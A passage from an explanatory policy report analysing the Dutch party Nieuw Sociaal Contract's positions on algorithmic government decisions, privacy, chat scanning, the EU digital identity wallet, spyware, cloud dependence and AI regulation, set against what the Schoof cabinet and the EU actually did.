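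The state secretary agreed that citizens needed more transparency. He wrote that the GDPR and the AI Act do not cover every decision that involves an algorithm, and that the General Administrative Law Act was not designed for such decisions. He nevertheless kept the scholars' proposal out of the pending bill, which would change the duty to give reasons, but not specifically for algorithms.

He announced two further inquiries. One would examine possible new rules in the act, and the other would examine what citizens want to know and which methods already work, such as the documents in which municipalities explain how they estimate the taxable value of homes. He also suggested giving the main points of an explanation in the decision letter and the details online. More than two years after parliament first asked for better protection, the government was still collecting views on what to require.

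A month before NSC's ministers left the cabinet, the bill amending the General Administrative Law Act was still a draft, so neither the citizen's loop nor a general right to make a mistake was law yet. It is unclear whether parliament had passed this bill or the social security enforcement bill by late 2026.

### Algorithms or the law

One objection to NSC's warning about algorithms is that people applying a harsh law did much of the harm in the benefits scandal. If the tax authority had selected families at random, it would have treated fewer foreigners unfairly, but a missing signature could still have cost a family a year's benefit. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents had received in error, it would still have checked many families unfairly but ruined few of them. The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, then changed its interpretation in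 October 2019 without any new law or software.

This objection doesn't excuse the use of the model, which helped determine who faced the harsh rules. Discrimination by nationality is wrong even if the check finds nothing. But the objection does show the limits of human review, because an official who examines a file carefully and then applies a harsh rule will still ruin the family.

NSC's program says that officials, politicians, judges and the media all failed to take citizens' distress seriously (p. 7), and that those who apply a law should look at its purpose and correct unintended harm (p. 8). In April 2024, Six Dijkstra said more bluntly that the people responsible at the tax authority, the benefits agency UWV, the student finance agency DUO and the city of Rotterdam had often ignored every warning about their fraud algorithms. He called this bad governance and worried that more rules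 for algorithms would not fix it.

The coalition parties PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB also looked beyond technology and acknowledged that policies, laws and the way agencies carried them out still hit some citizens too hard (p. 21). They wanted the highest administrative court, the ombudsman and both chambers of parliament to send the minister of the Interior a list of such cases every year. The Schoof cabinet planned to respond with an annual report called "Hardships and solutions" (p. 87). Of the plans in this area, this one came closest to addressing the main cause of the parents' losses.

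### The cost of personal contact

Desks, telephone lines and careful review all need staff. The cabinet combined its promise of a more accessible government with a 22 percent budget cut, which it linked to a substantial reduction in civil servants and hired consultants (p. 92). It also warned that agencies were already struggling to find enough people (p. 88).

The four coalition parties wanted to cut staff at the core ministries by more than their recent growth, but spare the agencies that carry out policy and serve the public (p. 20). If the cabinet kept to that, the cut would not fall on the people who answer the telephone. However, the cabinet did not repeat the exemption in its own passage on the 22 percent cut.

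Automation can also free up time for some of the contact. In the April 2024 debate, Van der Werf wanted AI to write routine letters so that officials had time for people in difficulty. More accurate flagging would save time too. In the invented example, reviewers who spend half an hour on each flagged file need 2,875 hours. If the model flagged only 2.5 percent of the correct applications and still found as many wrong ones, they would have 2,475 fewer files to read, saving more than 1,200 hours.

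Savings like these come only after an agency has improved its systems, but the cabinet wanted the cuts and the better service in the same term. The exemption also did not cover the core ministries, whose officials were still drafting the bill that the citizen's loop depended on.

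## Personal data, surveillance and artificial intelligence

Nieuw Sociaal Contract's 2023 program (p. 61) would let the government limit citizens' privacy for the common good only if it proves that the measure is necessary and the intrusion proportionate to the aim, chooses the least intrusive means, and accepts strong independent oversight. Laws that pose a high risk to fundamental rights would also get an expiry date, and the party wanted to consider adding such dates to existing laws.

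Much of this was already law. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with private life only where this is necessary in a democratic society, and judges take this to mean that the interference must also be proportionate. The court in The Hague applied this rule in the SyRI case. NSC's expiry date went further than existing law because it would require a law's supporters to find a majority to keep it, instead of leaving opponents to find one to repeal it. Supporters may also have to show that the law worked.

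### One database and a personal vault

Under the usual "once only" principle, citizens give the government a piece of information once and agencies pass it on to each other. Parents who have registered a baby with the municipality, for example, should not have to report the birth to the benefits office. The principle reduces paperwork but does not limit how many copies agencies keep.

NSC used the same term for a stricter design, which it called the Estonian model (p. 61). The government would store personal data only once, in its own database "and nowhere else". Anyone who wanted to consult the data would have to submit a query, which the system would record and report to the citizen. Citizens could then see who was using their data and file a complaint.

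Estonia's agencies keep data in separate registers, not in one database. Each register is the official source for certain data, and the agencies exchange information over a secure network. NSC's sentence could mean either one central database or one storage place for each piece of data. The second reading fits better with page 63 of the program, where the party warned that any system connected to the internet can be hacked and suggested decentralised storage for very sensitive data, such as passport biometrics.

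The Netherlands already has a central register of persons. It covers all residents, who number more than 18 million, and about 5 million non-residents, according to a government letter, 1848.nl's *Speerpunten identiteitsstelsel* (2026). Many organisations receive data from this register and keep their own copies. NSC's design would require them to delete those copies and send a query each time they need the data.

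In the benefits scandal, parents might have learned from reports of this kind, years earlier, that agencies were consulting a blacklist with their names on it, but they would still have had to prove the suspicion wrong. The design also needs an exception that the program does not mention, because detectives cannot notify a suspect every time they look up an address.

The party only wanted to explore a personal digital vault. Citizens would manage the vault and release data from it when they used a digital service. Someone applying for social housing could, for example, release proof that their income was below the limit. The vault would give citizens more control than a report after the fact, although people who depend on a benefit can hardly refuse to open it. If the vault held copies of data, it would also conflict with the rule that data exist in only one place.

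NSC kept both ideas in its draft program for the 2025 election, *Zorgen voor zekerheid!* (2025, p. 80). By then the party had become more positive about data sharing and wanted agencies to share data on their own initiative to find people who were missing out on support. Citizens would have the right to know what agencies shared and to refuse (pp. 7–8).

### Scanning private messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that could force companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Companies can still check these messages through client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a photo or text before the app encrypts it. The software can compare photos with a list of known abuse images, or try to recognise new ones and attempts by adults to groom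 children.

Nieuw Sociaal Contract called this mass surveillance (p. 62) and wrote that "our smartphone must not become a listening device." It argued that the intrusion was disproportionate and the algorithms seriously flawed, and it wanted the Netherlands to oppose the plan.

The plan does badly on NSC's own test, mainly because it affects everyone. As with benefit applications, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If one in a thousand harmless photos were wrongly flagged, a billion such photos would produce a million false alarms. Necessity is harder to judge. Abusers do use private chats, and companies' reports have led the police to some of them. Scanning only suspects' messages, with a judge's permission, would be less intrusive but could not find abusers whom nobody suspects yet, a drawback NSC did not discuss.

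In October 2024 the Schoof cabinet declined to support a compromise text on the regulation, after the intelligence service AIVD warned that scanning encrypted services would weaken digital security. In November 2025 the member states dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their negotiating position, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Critics objected that the new text still put pressure on companies to scan "voluntarily".

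Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan voluntarily, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The EU first allowed this in 2021 as a temporary exception to its privacy rules, then renewed the exception in 2024 and again in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). An expiry date of the kind NSC wanted forces legislators to vote again, but it does not guarantee that they will end the measure.

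Permanent rules were still under negotiation in early December 2026. A round of talks in late September had failed over the scanning of private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The European Parliament wants to allow only targeted surveillance approved by a judge, and by November the member states were apparently considering how to bypass Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

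On 1 December, the anoni.net community (2026) noted in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. A day later, Reuter reported on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, to remove the explicit protection of encryption from the voluntary scanning rules. The German bar association fears that this would allow client-side scanning after all. The campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

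In its 2025 draft, Nieuw Sociaal Contract again rejected "chat control" that uses back doors to get around encryption (p. 81). Its view of voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages is less clear, because the privacy test was written for the government and voluntary scanning is a company's decision that the law permits.

### The European digital identity

NSC also wanted the Dutch government to keep resisting a European digital identity (p. 62). If it came anyway, NSC wanted as few services as possible to have access to it, and said it must not undermine DigiD, the login that Dutch people use for government services. The EU adopted the law creating the digital identity in the spring of 2024, before NSC entered the cabinet.

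The law requires each member state to offer a wallet, an app for storing digital versions of documents such as an identity card, driving licence or diploma. The deadline is 24 December 2026, but a Latvian official responsible for digital policy said practically no country would meet it, and stressed that use would be optional (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The Dutch government is still building its own, the NL Wallet, for logging in, sharing data and signing documents. Its developers chose a decentralised design (developer.overheid.nl, *NL Wallet onder de motorkap*, 2026).

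This is close to the vault NSC wanted to explore. A good wallet can protect privacy better than existing methods, since a shop can check that a customer is over 18 without seeing a date of birth. The danger is that more companies will ask people to identify themselves once it becomes easy. *Bedrijven willen snellere invoering Europese id-wallets* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the bank ING, the postal company PostNL and the web shops' association Thuiswinkel.org are pressing for a faster introduction. European law also obliges banks and the largest online platforms to accept the wallet, so NSC is unlikely to get the small number of services it wanted.

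In 2025 the party supported online age checks for gambling, alcohol and pornography, but did not want to link them to a separate European identity card (Nieuw Sociaal Contract, p. 82).

### Spyware and payments

Spyware such as Pegasus and Predator gives an intruder access to someone's messages, camera and microphone without their knowledge. Nieuw Sociaal Contract would let Dutch police and intelligence services use it only when national security is in direct danger, under strict legal and democratic oversight (p. 62). The party also wants the government to consider who makes the software and which other countries buy it.

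Spyware intrudes far more deeply into one person's life than message scanning does, but the state can limit it to a few people and have a judge review each case, so it is easier to reconcile with the privacy test. NSC's limit was still stricter than Dutch law, which has allowed police to hack suspects' devices in serious criminal cases since 2019. Under the party's rule, police could not use phone spyware to investigate an ordinary murder.

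Payment monitoring, like message scanning, affects the whole population. Banks must watch their customers' transactions and report unusual ones to the authorities. NSC wrote that this was very expensive and greatly reduced privacy but achieved little, and that people should be able to pay without a company or government watching every transaction (p. 62). It wanted to work with other EU countries to revise the rules against money laundering.

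The party's claim that the present system produces poor results is important, because an ineffective measure cannot be necessary. But the party gave no figures and did not describe the "proportionate" methods that would replace the system. A bank that watches only known suspects will miss criminals who use an unknown person's account. Cash would allow private payments, at least for small amounts.

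### Real names and shared files

Two of NSC's demands are hard to reconcile with its test. The party wanted large online platforms to record the real identity behind every account or face heavy fines (p. 61). Platforms would have to give the police the identity of anyone who broke the rules, for example by spreading hatred.

Users could still post under a nickname, and victims of threats would have a better chance of finding out who was behind them. But platforms would have to identify millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and hackers could steal the resulting files. The police can already request the data a platform has on a particular suspect, which is less intrusive. The proposal did not mention a judge or an expiry date. The European wallet would be an obvious way for platforms to check identities, although NSC wanted to keep services away from it. The digital chapter of the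 2025 draft does not include the demand.

The other demand, in the 2023 chapter on public safety, was to let agencies share sensitive data, under clear legal conditions, whenever this was important for tackling crime or nuisance. NSC complained that privacy rules left information about the same crime or criminal scattered across agencies, which did not know what the others had (p. 66).

There is a good case for agencies sharing data when, for example, a municipality is about to give a permit to a business that the police suspect of laundering drug money. But "important" is a weaker standard than "necessary", and nuisance covers much less serious behaviour than organised crime. Five pages earlier, the party blamed unchecked sharing between agencies for what happened to families on the blacklist. Clear legal conditions would help only if they also required agencies to correct false information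 everywhere they had sent it, a requirement missing from the passage.

In 2025 Nieuw Sociaal Contract tried to combine the two positions. It said agencies could share data if this helped people or demonstrably kept society safe, but should be very reluctant to track or profile individuals (p. 80).

### More powers in the coalition agreement

The coalition parties were more interested in security. PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB agreed to step up the fight against money laundering and improve information sharing (p. 21). NSC may have influenced the promise of privacy safeguards and the concern for honest people who face endless questions when they open a bank account or buy a house. NSC had also wanted less monitoring of payments, but the parties did not promise this.

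New Social Contract also planned to adapt the powers of the intelligence services to digital developments and to update the law on those services as soon as possible (p. 22). The services would get more powers and money to counter economic espionage (p. 23). A study would examine whether the Netherlands needed an organisation like France's DGSI, a domestic intelligence service that also has police powers. Such an organisation would be a considerable change, because the Dutch AIVD cannot arrest anyone.

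Other plans included reading asylum seekers' mobile phones (p. 5) and using genealogical DNA databases to solve old crimes (p. 23). A DNA match can expose relatives who never consented. These passages do not mention independent oversight or an expiry date, the two parts of the privacy test that would have constrained such powers most.

The Schoof cabinet paid more attention to privacy in its chapter on good governance. It called compliance with the GDPR fundamental, above all by the government, and promised to strengthen the position of data protection officers and to be strict about the use of facial recognition (p. 88). It did not adopt NSC's expiry dates there. In 2025 NSC went further and wanted to keep facial recognition cameras out of public spaces and supermarkets.

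### Dependence on American technology

Privacy rules do only so much if the government does not control the computers that hold the data. In 2023 Nieuw Sociaal Contract warned of an undesirable dependence on large American companies for cloud storage, AI models, other software and cybersecurity (p. 61). It wanted the Netherlands and the EU to support their own technology industry. It also wanted the government to keep sensitive data on its own premises where possible, or in specific cases with national cloud companies under state supervision (p. 63).

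American companies may have to hand over data to the US government even if they store it in Europe, and that government can forbid them to serve particular customers. By 2025 NSC was more worried about such bans. It wrote that no foreign country should be able to shut down the Dutch government digitally with a single decree, and it wanted to urgently reduce the use of the American cloud (p. 80).

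The planned sale of Solvinity, a Dutch company that provides the platform for DigiD, to an American buyer has since led to questions in parliament. Barbara Kathmann and a colleague asked about the role of pension funds in the sale, and the government replied in 1848.nl's *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Kathmann en Bolhuis* (2026). In October 2026 the government wrote to the House again about the future of DigiD and the option of buying Solvinity itself, in 1848.nl's *Reactie op openstaande moties en verzoeken ten aanzien van het dossier Solvinity* (2026). NSC had feared that a European identity would undermine DigiD, but Solvinity's ownership turned out to be the more immediate concern.

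### Artificial intelligence

The 2023 program has no separate AI policy. Nieuw Sociaal Contract did not explain what the strict legislation it wanted on algorithms and AI should prohibit (p. 62). The technology bureau it proposed for the House would help MPs make laws as well as check the government (p. 61). The party's most specific demand was an EU rule requiring AI developers to add visible and invisible watermarks when users imitate real people with their software.

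The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar duty. Developers must mark artificial images, sound, video and text, whether or not they imitate real people, in a way that other software can detect. Those who publish a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a person or event, must disclose that it is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving developers more time for systems already on the market. Labels work mainly when people follow the law, since a fraudster can use software that adds no watermark or try to remove one. In 2025 NSC therefore also wanted to make it a crime to create and spread deepfakes, and to require their rapid removal (p. 81).

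In the coalition agreement, PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB wrote that AI had benefits for the government but that its use must meet conditions to ensure safety, privacy and legal protection (p. 20). They did not specify the conditions. They promised to make government and society resilient against disinformation and deepfakes. They also promised the House more support for research, but not the technology bureau, which NSC was still asking for in 2025.

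The Schoof cabinet promised to protect public values in AI systems (p. 89) and set aside money for "considered use of AI" in public services (p. 93). Its most practical step was to relax the government's position on generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In December 2023 the previous cabinet had largely barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT unless the government had a contract for them, because of privacy and copyright risks. In April 2025 state secretary Szabó replaced this with a position that lets all public bodies use generative AI if they assess the risks first and meet other conditions.

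In its 2025 draft, Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC) wanted the government to use AI where it was helpful, preferably with models that run locally or are under Dutch or European control, so that technology companies could not train their models on citizens' data (p. 81). It supported an AI facility in Groningen and the Dutch language model GPT-NL (p. 82). NSC had called for strict legislation in 2023, but now backed a simpler AI Act, provided this did not weaken privacy or human dignity. It still wanted a scientific standard for government models and algorithms, and now called for it to be mandatory.

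Neither of the party's digital chapters discusses the risks of highly advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. The subject was already on the political agenda in 2023. Within weeks of the program's publication, the Netherlands and 27 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. It is unclear whether NSC's MPs took a position on these risks in parliament. The 2025 draft comes closest in a point about employment, where the party expected AI to have large and uncertain effects, good and bad, and wanted companies to retrain their staff (p. 81).
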